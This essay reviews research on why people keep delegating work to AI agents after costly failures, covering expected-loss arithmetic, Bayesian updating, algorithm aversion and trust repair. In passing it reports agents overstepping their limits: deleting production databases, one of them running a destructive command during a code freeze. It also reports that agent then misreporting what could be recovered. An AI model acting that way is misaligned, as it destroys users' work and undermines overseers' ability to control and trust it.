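Using AI does not necessarily teach people how much time it saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,691 people on very simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist. On average, they expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, which was not clearly different from zero. The study then assigned some participants to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they overestimated its time savings by more.

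These tasks all take less than five minutes, and much of the time with AI was spent writing the prompt. Prompt writing takes up a smaller share of the time when an agent works alone for an hour, so the error probably won't be the same size there. But the experiment suggests that using AI more won't automatically give people a better idea of B.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), by the same researchers, suggests a possible reason. In this related experiment, AI made tasks feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but saved no time overall. People may take the lower effort as a sign of speed. The lower effort is still a benefit, and a user who ends the day less tired can reasonably include it in B.

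#### What reaches the employer

A programmer's gain from AI can also be larger than the firm's. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public work of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. AI tools, including autonomous agents, cumulatively increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

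*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern at 718 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of work items they completed did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the extra code piled up awaiting review. Firms chose when to adopt agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, though the researchers compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

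In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who worked with coding agents wrote more accurate code at first but understood it less well, and they did no better when they had to extend it. They still preferred having the agent. Someone who doesn't understand their own code will probably need longer to repair it after an accident, so a larger L may offset part of what the agent saves on ordinary days.

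### Paying for supervision

Supervising agents can use up much of their benefit. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports on a survey of technical workers in which 67 people described how they had lost time with coding agents. Almost half mentioned wrong or poor output, 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned checking, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved. Agents increased the mental load for 31% of the technical users and reduced it for 51%. Respondents' estimates of the hours they had saved also left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

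Supervising less also changes p, because p depends on m. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate and how hard to check. In one common version, more checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns.

Suppose an unsupervised agent has a $20,000 failure once in 500 tasks, and every $5 of checking prevents three-quarters of the remaining failures. With no checking, the expected loss is $40 per task, which cancels the benefit. Five dollars of checking gives the original example, with its net value of $25. Ten dollars cuts the failure rate to 1 in 8,000 and raises the net value to $27.50. Fifteen dollars is too much, because the net value falls to about $24.40.

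The user in the example should therefore check a little more than they do. Someone who stopped checking would save $5 a task but add $30 to the expected loss. They might not notice for months, since the saving appears on every task and the loss on only one in 500. Real checks also vary more in how well they prevent losses. Reading a summary of an agent's work won't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds, but requiring approval for each deletion might.

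### The size of the loss

L is often the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on whether the user can undo the damage. Railway held another copy of PocketOS's data, which limited the damage to a weekend of severe disruption and some weeks of cleanup. Without that copy, the same command would have permanently erased three months of PocketOS's customers' bookings.

The Swedish television producer Mastiff was less fortunate with its backup. In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that Mastiff had let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* that was due to start on 22 November. The story spread quickly, in articles such as Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026).

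An agent probably wasn't responsible. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4, the channel due to show the series, investigated and found human error with no AI involved. TV4's first denial was vaguer, and Landymore pointed out that it didn't quite exclude AI. The later finding does, but it comes from the broadcaster itself and contradicts the newspaper's sources. If TV4 is right, this was an accident that people caused without AI, and a fair comparison has to include such accidents too.

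The case is still useful for estimating L, because a backup matters just as much when a person deletes the files, and here the backup didn't work. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated *Aftonbladet*'s figure of hundreds of days of lost work. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had to postpone it until 2027. If the footage had also been lost, the only remedy would have been to refilm everything.

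How much a backup lowers L therefore depends on how reliably it works. Suppose restoring a database costs $500, losing it for good costs $200,000, and the backup fails one time in ten. The average loss is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 200,000 = $20,450, about the same as in the original example. If the user practices restoring the data, fixes what goes wrong and cuts the backup's failure rate to one in 100, the average loss falls to $2,495. With one agent failure in 2,000 tasks, the expected cost per task drops from about $10 to $1.25, even though the agent fails just as often.

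Backups can't reverse every loss. A customer list is no longer secret once an agent has emailed it to a stranger, and SaaStr couldn't recall its invitations. The user has to stop actions like these before they happen.

### Cheaper remedies than quitting

A serious failure may convince a user that p is much higher than they thought. Suppose the user in the original example now puts p at 1 in 400. The expected loss becomes $50 a task, so the user would lose an average of $15 a task by continuing as before. Quitting would be better than continuing this way, but the user has other options.

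| What the user does next | B | m | p | L | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues unchanged | $40 | $5 | 1/400 | $20,000 | −$15 |
| Stops using the agent | – | – | – | – | $0 |
| Adds a tested backup, at $1 a task | $40 | $6 | 1/400 | $2,000 | $29 |
| Keeps the agent out of the live system | $25 | $5 | 1/4,000 | $20,000 | $15 |

The figures are invented, and the ranking would be different for a user whose losses no backup could reduce. But they show why a user can be right to keep an agent even after accepting that it is five times as dangerous as it seemed. Replit also limited potential losses when it separated development and live databases. After a failure, a user therefore has more options than stopping or continuing as before.

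Narrowing the agent's scope can be worthwhile even when nothing has gone wrong, because individual tasks can differ greatly from the average. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the severity of a failure and the difficulty of checking the result among the ways tasks differ. Suppose that a failure would cost $1,000 on nine tasks out of ten and $191,000 on the tenth. The average cost of a failure is still $20,000, and if the chance of failure is 1 in 2,000, the average net value of delegating a task is still $25. But delegating each of the nine ordinary tasks gains $34.50 on average, while delegating the tenth loses $60.50. By not delegating the tenth, the user would gain an average of $310.50 from every ten tasks instead of $250.

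### Losses too large or too distant for the sum

The $25 is an average over thousands of tasks, so it is a good guide only for someone who can survive the losses along the way. A single $20,000 failure could bankrupt a firm with $15,000 in the bank, however much the next 2,000 tasks would have earned. Such a firm may be right to turn down a delegation that a richer firm should accept.

The calculation also leaves out losses to anyone but the user. If each failure cost the user $20,000 and the user's customers another $60,000, delegating would still be worth $25 a task to the user, but the user and customers together would lose an average of $5 a task.

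## How people learn from an agent's errors

An unrecoverable loss is still evidence about future failures. The user in the earlier example expected the agent to cause a $20,000 failure once in 2,000 tasks, and it has now caused one within the first 500. That should raise the user's estimate of p, the chance of failure per task. The more evidence the old estimate was based on, the less it should rise.

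### What one failure should teach

Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine an earlier estimate with new evidence. A simple version treats the earlier estimate as a record of imagined past tasks. Let p₀ be the estimated failure rate beforehand, and let n₀ be the number of tasks' worth of evidence behind it. If the agent then fails k times in n real tasks, the new estimate is all the failures divided by all the tasks, imagined and real:

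p₁ = (n₀p₀ + k)/(n₀ + n)

Suppose the user had good enough grounds for the original estimate to count it as a record of 2,000 tasks with one failure. Adding one real failure in 500 tasks makes two failures in 2,500 tasks, or 1 in 1,250. The expected loss rises from $10 to $16 a task, so delegating is still worth $19 a task.

If the estimate was closer to a guess and carries only as much weight as 100 tasks, it adds 0.05 of an imagined failure. The new estimate is then 1.05 failures in 600 tasks (about 1 in 571). This equals the break-even failure probability, so the user has no financial reason to continue or to stop.

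| Evidence behind the original estimate | New estimate after one failure in 500 tasks | Net value per task | New estimate if the very first task fails | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tasks | 1 in 1,250 | $19 | 1 in 1,000 | $15 |
| 100 tasks | 1 in 571 | $0 | 1 in 96 | −$173 |
| 10 tasks | 1 in 507 | −$4 | 1 in 11 | −$1,792 |

People who see the same failure can therefore reason correctly and still make different decisions. In this example, anyone whose initial estimate carries as much weight as evidence from at least 800 tasks should keep delegating even if the failure comes on the agent's first task. Someone with almost no prior evidence should stop if it comes within roughly the first 570 tasks.

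Few users have delegated 2,000 tasks themselves. They could learn from other people's results, but only if they know how many tasks those people delegated as well as how many went wrong. Crane knew of earlier cases in which Cursor's agents had destroyed people's work, but a list of such cases shows only that this can happen, not how often.

The formula also ignores near misses and assumes that every task carries the same risk. Once Crane has replaced the token that let an agent delete his database, that failure is weaker evidence about the next task. Tasks completed without errors also become weaker evidence when a vendor puts a new model into the agent.

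### What a clean record shows

Most users, most of the time, have no serious failures to learn from. After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three).

To derive it, suppose the failure rate is p and the tasks are independent. The chance of n clean tasks in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of users would see n clean tasks in a row.

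After 500 clean tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 1 in 167. That is more than three times the break-even rate in the example, so months of perfect work can't rule out that the agent loses its user money. Bringing the bound down to break-even would take about 1,700 clean tasks, or more than three years at ten a week. If a failure cost $200,000, it would take about 17,000 clean tasks.

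Users can't learn much about an agent's failure rate from a single failure. With one failure in 500 tasks, a 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 9,700 to 1 in 105. An individual user's record is thus nearly always too short to show whether an expensive failure is rare enough to accept. Users therefore have to rely mostly on their prior beliefs and their habits in responding to errors.

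### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on how people respond to an algorithm's errors suggest that users would stop delegating to an agent after it fails. Algorithm aversion means abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five studies, all using statistical forecasting models.

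In the first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had performed, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own results, a second saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

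The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. According to a reanalysis of the data in *An example data analysis*, 116 of the 181 participants who had not seen the model perform chose it (64%), compared with only 44 of the 180 who had (24%). Seeing their own mistakes did not similarly discourage people from choosing their own forecasts. Even participants who had seen the model outperform them were less likely to choose it than those who knew nothing about its record.

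The size of the effect varied a lot. Another of the studies asked 1,036 people online to rank US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which the human forecasts had almost twice the model's average error. *Reproducing the original findings*, which recounts those data, shows that 302 of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform chose it (57%), while 217 of the 508 who had seen it make mistakes still did (43%). That is a drop of about 14 percentage points, compared with 40 in the first study.

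Participants' beliefs changed more sensibly than their choices. Before seeing any forecasts in the airline study, they expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six correctly. People who had seen the model's performance and their own lowered their estimate for the model to about 16, still far too high, and expected only about nine from themselves. Yet among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, seeing it perform cut the share choosing it from 63% to 55%.

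Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. People who already use an agent for their work may well choose the agent in the same situation, because going back to manual work would mean changing how they work.

### A little control

People are more willing to use a model they know is imperfect if they can modify its forecasts. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 people predicted students' percentiles on a mathematics test. The researchers told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or use only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did.

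People were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a later experiment, 47% of participants who couldn't adjust the forecasts chose the model, compared with 68% of those who could move them by up to two percentiles, 71% of those allowed five and 71% of those allowed ten. Most didn't use all the freedom they had, and those allowed ten percentiles moved the forecasts by about five on average.

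Control also affected how people reacted to errors. In their last experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 people make ten forecasts with the model. Some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only those who could not adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied with the process and less confident in it, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate. In the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely on the model completely, compared with 12% of the others.

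Users of agents write the instructions, revise the plan, approve actions and interrupt the work, which gives them far more control than participants had in the forecasting experiments. If the forecasting result carries over, this involvement should make users more forgiving, and it might do so even when it does nothing to prevent the next failure. Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by at most two percentiles could barely change them, but they were almost as willing to use the model as those who could adjust them by ten. An approval prompt that a user clicks through without reading could have a similar effect, though these studies didn't test that.

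### Does the aversion last?

Later reviews suggest that resistance to AI in general is modest and shrinking. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people responded to AI less favorably by 0.21 standard deviations, a small difference. The difference was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. These results cover all kinds of reactions to AI, so they don't show that people have become more forgiving of an AI that has just made a mistake.

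The kind of task also matters. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another review, of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Much of the work people give coding agents, such as fixing bugs, probably meets both conditions.

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, so they capture first reactions. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days with advice from an algorithm or a person. People used inaccurate advice less when it came from the algorithm. This difference was strong at first and tended to fade. If reactions to agents fade similarly, more users would say they intend to leave a day after a failure than a month after it.

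Some mistakes reduce reliance more than others. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognize as mistakes. In four experiments, people were less likely to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make them. Deleting a database is a very blatant mistake, so it is harder to explain why Lemkin and Crane kept delegating by saying that they didn't recognize the failure.

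### Why agents in daily use may be different

In four of the five 2015 studies, participants could easily make the forecasts themselves instead of relying on the model, and in the first study they made forecasts whichever option they chose. Someone who can't program has no such alternative when an agent breaks the app it wrote for them. Comparing the model with themselves may also have made participants a little uncomfortable. People were more likely to choose the model over another participant's forecasts than over their own, so Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace.

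The forecasting participants also saw a different pattern of errors than an agent's user does. A forecasting model is slightly wrong almost every time, and participants could see this in the feedback after each forecast. An agent may finish several hundred tasks well enough and then destroy something. A finding about frequent small errors may not hold for rare, severe ones.

Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which was a fair assumption because the model was a fixed formula. Users can correct an agent in plain English or add a rule to its instructions, so it may look more like a colleague who will do better next time, but its improvement depends on whether it follows the new rule.

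Even without these differences, people may simply continue with what they have already chosen. TWI Kreuzlingen's *trust in interactions with ai systems* describes a lottery experiment in which people decided each round whether to let an algorithm choose for them. They tended to stick with their first decision, whether or not it was to delegate. A payoff of zero made them more likely to stop using one of the two algorithms on offer, but not the other.

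### What people will pay after seeing errors

In a more recent experiment, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*) showed 577 US adults a generative AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five of the ten were wrong, depending on the group. The experiment then measured reliance by having participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 whenever it succeeded.

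The bidding rule gave participants a reason to bid what they thought using the tool was worth. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and wrote a prompt for the tool, while the others couldn't use it. Participants who bid too high risked overpaying, and those who bid too low could miss a price they would have been happy to pay.

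The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so more errors reduced reliance, but not by much. For comparison, someone who cared only about the average payoff (a risk-neutral person) and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would bid up to $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five. The last two figures are a simple calculation and do not come from the study.

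| Errors in ten | Average bid | Risk-neutral value at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Extra errors lowered the actual bids by only $0.06, while the calculated values fell by $0.20. Participants were not too forgiving, though, because they bid less than the calculated value in every group. They were already wary after a single error, when they bid as if the tool would succeed only 54% of the time.

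Even perfect Bayesian updating could produce bids this flat. Someone who began by expecting a 39% success rate, and held that belief as firmly as if they had already seen about 23 tasks, would bid exactly $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. This calculation also comes from outside the study, and it shows only that the bids alone can't distinguish stubbornness from a strong prior belief.

The comparison has other limits. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. Writing a prompt takes effort, some people dislike gambling even for small sums, and the rules capped bids below $0.50. Most importantly, participants only watched the errors. A wrong diagram cost them at most a ten-cent bonus for guessing whether the tool would get it right. Someone whose customers arrive to find they have no bookings may react quite differently.

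Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at something simple seems harder to predict. The average bids were $0.23 for easy diagrams and $0.25 for hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis did find a significant difference after five errors among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. People who follow AI regularly may already expect it to do hard tasks well and still fail at easy ones.

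### Beliefs that move halfway

Bids depend on both what people believe and how they feel about risk. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured beliefs directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants did three kinds of task with what looked like one AI system. The researchers wrote its answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did the three kinds in random order, with ten rounds of each.

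In every round, participants either answered the task themselves or delegated it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. To work out how much each person's estimate should change, the researchers had asked them at the start what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right or wrong. Someone who says they would go from 50% to 60% after one correct answer is treating their initial belief as equivalent to having seen the AI get two of four tasks right, since (2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 60%. The updating formula then gives how much their estimate should change after each later answer.

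People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have (the best estimate is 52%). If the user with 100 tasks' worth of evidence did the same after the $20,000 failure, their estimate of the failure rate would rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 890 instead of 1 in 571. They would still think delegating was worth about $12.50 a task when it was worth nothing. This is only an illustration, because the AI in this experiment erred constantly, while costly failures are rare.

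Participants also underreacted to correct answers, so a user who started out distrustful would take too long to trust the agent. Underreacting keeps people delegating after a failure mainly when they already thought well of the agent.

Beliefs also carried over from one kind of task to the next. A person who finished one task with a belief ten points higher than someone else's started the next about three points higher, although the AI's accuracy differed between the tasks. Biswas and colleagues treated starting afresh as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict because a system's work on one task usually provides some evidence about its work on another. But a user can easily give that evidence too much weight. An owner who has seen an agent write good reports for four months has learned little about how safely it sends mass email. SaaStr made roughly this move from reports to mass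 email with 10K.

Participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate. At any given level of that belief, they delegated less when they were confident in their own ability. This fits the idea that people stay with an agent when they have no easy alternative. If the same failure lowered two users' opinions of an agent equally, the one who knows how to do the work by hand would be more likely to stop delegating it.

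### Rare failures and daily experience

People are especially likely to misjudge a risk when they learn about it only from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) contrasts two ways of learning the odds. Someone who reads a weather forecast or a medicine leaflet gets a description of the risk, while someone deciding whether to back up a hard drive usually has only their own past to go on. People who learn from experience give rare events less weight than people who read a description, a difference known as the description-experience gap.

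Barron and Erev found this in repeated choices in 2003. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble lost 3.2 on average, so the certain loss was slightly better, but people who learned from the outcomes chose the gamble 60% of the time. The gamble lost nothing nine times out of ten. Deciding whether to supervise an agent is a similar choice, because supervision takes a little effort on every task, while skipping it risks a large loss on very few.

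Part of the gap is due to chance in how many failures each person sees. Suppose 1,000 users each give an agent 500 tasks, and the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. About 779 of them will see no failure, 195 will see one and 26 will see more than one. Most users' experience therefore makes the agent look safer than it is, while a single failure makes it look four times as dangerous. Averaging all 1,000 records gives the correct rate, which no single user's record shows.

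Researchers disagree about whether luck in which cases people see fully explains why they underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that it does, since small samples tend to miss rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for this. One possible reason is that people rely on a few past cases when they choose. If a user goes by the last 50 tasks, they will see no failures about 98% of the time from an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. Even at the break-even rate of 1 in 571, they will see none about 92% of the time.

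The gap explains why people delegate freely before a disaster better than it explains why they continue straight afterwards. Mittal and colleagues linked it to their finding that people who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate again. But someone who has just lost a database has seen the rare event, and their experience now overstates how often it happens. Based on that experience alone, they should become more cautious. The gap can explain why they keep delegating if they have also seen thousands of tasks go well, or once enough weeks have passed without trouble that they no longer think of the loss when judging the agent.

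People who only read about the failure, by contrast, have a vivid description of a rare event, which people tend to overweight. Millions saw Crane's post. A reader who had never used an agent didn't have Crane's uneventful days to compare the failure with, and could easily conclude that deleted databases are a common hazard.

### Users who are burned early

Learning from experience can also make people too cautious. That mistake is harder to undo, because someone who stops trying something after a bad early experience never collects the evidence that would show they had been unlucky. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and from then on avoided cold ones too.

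Suppose the agent fails on the 50th task for the user whose original estimate was worth 100 tasks. The new estimate is 1.05 failures in 150 tasks, or 1 in 143. Delegating now appears to lose $105 a task, so the user sensibly stops. If the true rate is still 1 in 2,000, they give up $25 on every task from then on. Another 450 tasks without a failure would bring their estimate back to break-even, but they won't see those tasks because they have stopped delegating.

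Now suppose a different user's agent fails once in 200 tasks, but the user believes it fails once in 2,000. They lose an average of $65 per task without knowing it. Because they keep delegating, they have about a 92% chance of at least one failure within 500 tasks. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) explains that people who avoid what they think is bad will correct their overestimates of an option's value but not their underestimates. The paper extends the argument to people who use an option less without dropping it. A user who cuts back to one task a week may recover from a bad first impression, but it will take years.

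After a serious failure, a user can keep learning about the agent by giving it tasks in a copy of the system where nothing valuable can break. Tasks that go well there are good evidence only about failures that could also occur in the copy. Colleagues' results help too, provided the colleagues report the uneventful tasks as well as the failures.

### Which users each effect describes

The description-experience gap should apply to heavy users who have seen few failures, such as people with hundreds of mostly successful Claude Code sessions. They will tend to neglect the risk of a failure they haven't yet had. The hot stove effect should apply to newcomers whose agent fails in the first few weeks, if they are free to stop using it and have another way to do the work. Surveys of frequent users will include hardly any of these newcomers, because they will have quit. Employees whose firms require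 the agent can't quit, so a bad first impression is more likely to wear off.

Algorithm aversion applies to people who can easily do the job themselves and have to accept the agent's output as is. An experienced bookkeeper who couldn't correct an agent's entries might drop it after a few wrong ones, even if it made fewer mistakes than the bookkeeper did. Going by the 2018 experiments, the same bookkeeper would probably be much more tolerant if they could edit each entry.

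Lemkin's case doesn't fit the hot stove effect neatly. The deletion came early enough in his project that it could have driven a new user away for good, but he got the data back, so the failure did less harm than it first seemed. He also had an app he already knew, and Replit responded quickly.

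## Trust repair after an agent's failure

Trust repair is anything someone says or does to restore trust after a failure. Replit's response to the deletion combined several kinds, including a refund for Lemkin and changes to its product. If trust repair works, it could explain why people keep delegating after a costly failure, since an apology or a fix would raise the trust that the failure lowered. Whether trust should recover depends on what the failure revealed and on whether the repair changes anything about the next task.

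### Three grounds for trust

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argued that people judge someone's trustworthiness by their ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill in the relevant area, integrity is honesty and adherence to a set of principles, and benevolence is goodwill towards the person doing the trusting, free of selfish or profit-seeking motives. Esterwood applies the same criteria to robots in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

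A failure can damage trust in an agent's ability, integrity or benevolence without damaging the other two. An agent that writes a faulty database query lacks ability. Replit's agent was able to write the command that deleted Lemkin's data, but it ran the command during a code freeze and then gave a false account of what he could recover. Both actions count against its integrity, if integrity means following rules and telling the truth, regardless of what happens inside the system. Users would have reason to doubt an agent's benevolence if it steered them towards a more expensive plan because the vendor earned more from it.

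Many people don't judge software by its integrity or benevolence. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people about chatbots. About two-thirds of the written answers described chatbots as lacking human qualities such as emotion or consciousness. On responsibility, 39% of answers called chatbots mere program code and 31% pointed to the humans behind them. People who think this way can still care about integrity and benevolence, but they will look for them in the company.

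### What each repair can restore

Most experiments on trust repair test four kinds of statement: apologies, explanations, denials and promises. According to Esterwood, researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness, explanations by informing people, and promises by turning attention from the past to the future. They think denials work by misinforming people, since the party at fault usually issues them. Companies can also pay compensation or change the product.

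| Repair | Example after an agent deletes a database | Ground it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | The agent expresses regret and admits fault | Benevolence, integrity | Whether the agent is any more capable |
| Explanation | The agent reports that a token had more access than its name suggested | Ability, and integrity if the account is true | Whether anyone has removed the cause |
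| Denial | The vendor blames the hosting company | Whichever ground the accusation concerns | Who was really at fault |
| Promise | The agent undertakes to ask before deleting anything | Integrity, future ability | Whether the agent will keep to it |
| Compensation | The vendor refunds the subscription | Benevolence | Whether the next failure is less likely |
| Technical fix | The vendor removes the agent's access to live data | Ability of the product as a whole | Failures by other routes |

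The third column is partly guesswork, because researchers have not firmly established which repair restores which ground.

Compensation also differs from the other repairs because it reduces the loss itself. The reduction can be trivial. Refunding a $50 subscription after a $20,000 failure covers 0.25% of the damage. A vendor that covered the whole loss every time would have a strong reason to make failures rarer, so a standing commitment to pay would be better evidence of future reliability than a single refund. Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier research in which an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation improved trust more than compensation alone, although compensation may have left people more satisfied at the time.

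### Mistakes of competence and of integrity

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), an experiment on people by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, is the standard comparison for research on machines. Participants watched a job interview with an accountant who had allegedly filed an incorrect tax return for a client. Some learned that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had broken them on purpose to please the client. She then either apologized or denied responsibility.

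An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. The usual explanation is that one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, since capable people make mistakes too, while one act of cheating is strong evidence of dishonesty, since honest people rarely cheat. An apology confirms the lapse, which does the accused person little harm if the lapse was a mistake but a lot if it was cheating. Denial backfired, though, when later evidence showed that the accused person was guilty.

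Users can see the same agent failure as a lapse in competence or as disregard for a rule. SaaStr's team treated the brunch email as a lapse in competence when they compared it to a human marketing manager's slip and forgave the agent. The results for humans suggest that an apology would have helped much less if the team had seen the email as disregard for a written rule. People who regard an agent as a tool may be readier to see its failures as malfunctions, and therefore to forgive them, even when the agent has broken a rule it had been given.

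People may make a similar distinction with chatbots. Ashktorab and colleagues' participants were more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after it made a time-zone mistake with a reservation than after it invented a research citation or suggested careers based on gender stereotypes. An invented citation looks more like dishonesty than a time-zone mistake does. But the errors also differed in other ways, and participants' anger and intention to stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly between them.

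The denial result has not been replicated with robots. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction), found two experiments that compared denials after different kinds of failure, and neither detected a difference. Participants in robot experiments usually see the robot make the mistake, so they have little reason to doubt that it was responsible. Coding agents often leave a record of the commands they ran, so denials would probably work no better for them.

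### Apologies from robots

Verbal repair had mixed results in the 22 experiments that Esterwood and Robert reviewed. Apologies restored trust in three experiments, failed in two and reduced trust in one, and in two others the effect depended on timing. Explanations restored trust in one and failed in five. In one experiment, explanations worked less well the more severe the failure was, which is discouraging for repairing trust after a failure such as a lost database. Many of the experiments were small, and the review excluded chatbots.

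Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tracked people's trust in a robot as it succeeded and failed. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. In each task, it first succeeded and showed a glad face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each success and failure.

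| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The 44% recovery in trust is (65.6 − 57.0)/(76.5 − 57.0), which is measured against the peak rating students gave just after seeing the robot succeed. They had rated it 65.3 before working with it, so measured against that starting point, trust recovered fully after the apology in the fetching task. Because every student received the apology, the study can't show how much trust would have recovered without one.

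After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth, which included friendliness and communication, returned to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence, which had fallen furthest, recovered only to the low 60s. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology. Several of the pessimists said that on a noisy building site under time pressure, they would rather have immediate action than an apology.

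#### When the failures repeat

After one failure, 90% of Naderi and colleagues' students would have given the robot another similar task. After two, 63% would.

Esterwood and Robert tested a longer run of failures in an experiment described in *Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023). In a virtual warehouse, 240 people each worked with a robot that picked boxes for them to check against a serial number. The team gained a point for each correct box and lost one for each incorrect box. The robot sometimes brought the wrong box, and after each mistake it apologized, explained, denied responsibility or promised to do better, depending on the participant's group.

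After three mistakes, none of the four repair strategies had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity, though they may have recovered part of the loss. Denials did worst, and the other three were about equally effective. The researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show when the strategies became less effective. In a related experiment that tracked trust over time, the choice of strategy made a significant difference only after the second mistake.

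Promises may be riskier than apologies. A robot that brings the wrong box after apologizing has made another mistake, but one that promised to get it right has also broken its word, so its failure is one of integrity as well as ability. An agent that promises never to touch the live database again takes the same risk, and it usually can't guarantee that it will keep the promise. This extra loss of trust didn't appear in the warehouse study, though, where promises did about as well as apologies.

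### What an agent's apology is evidence of

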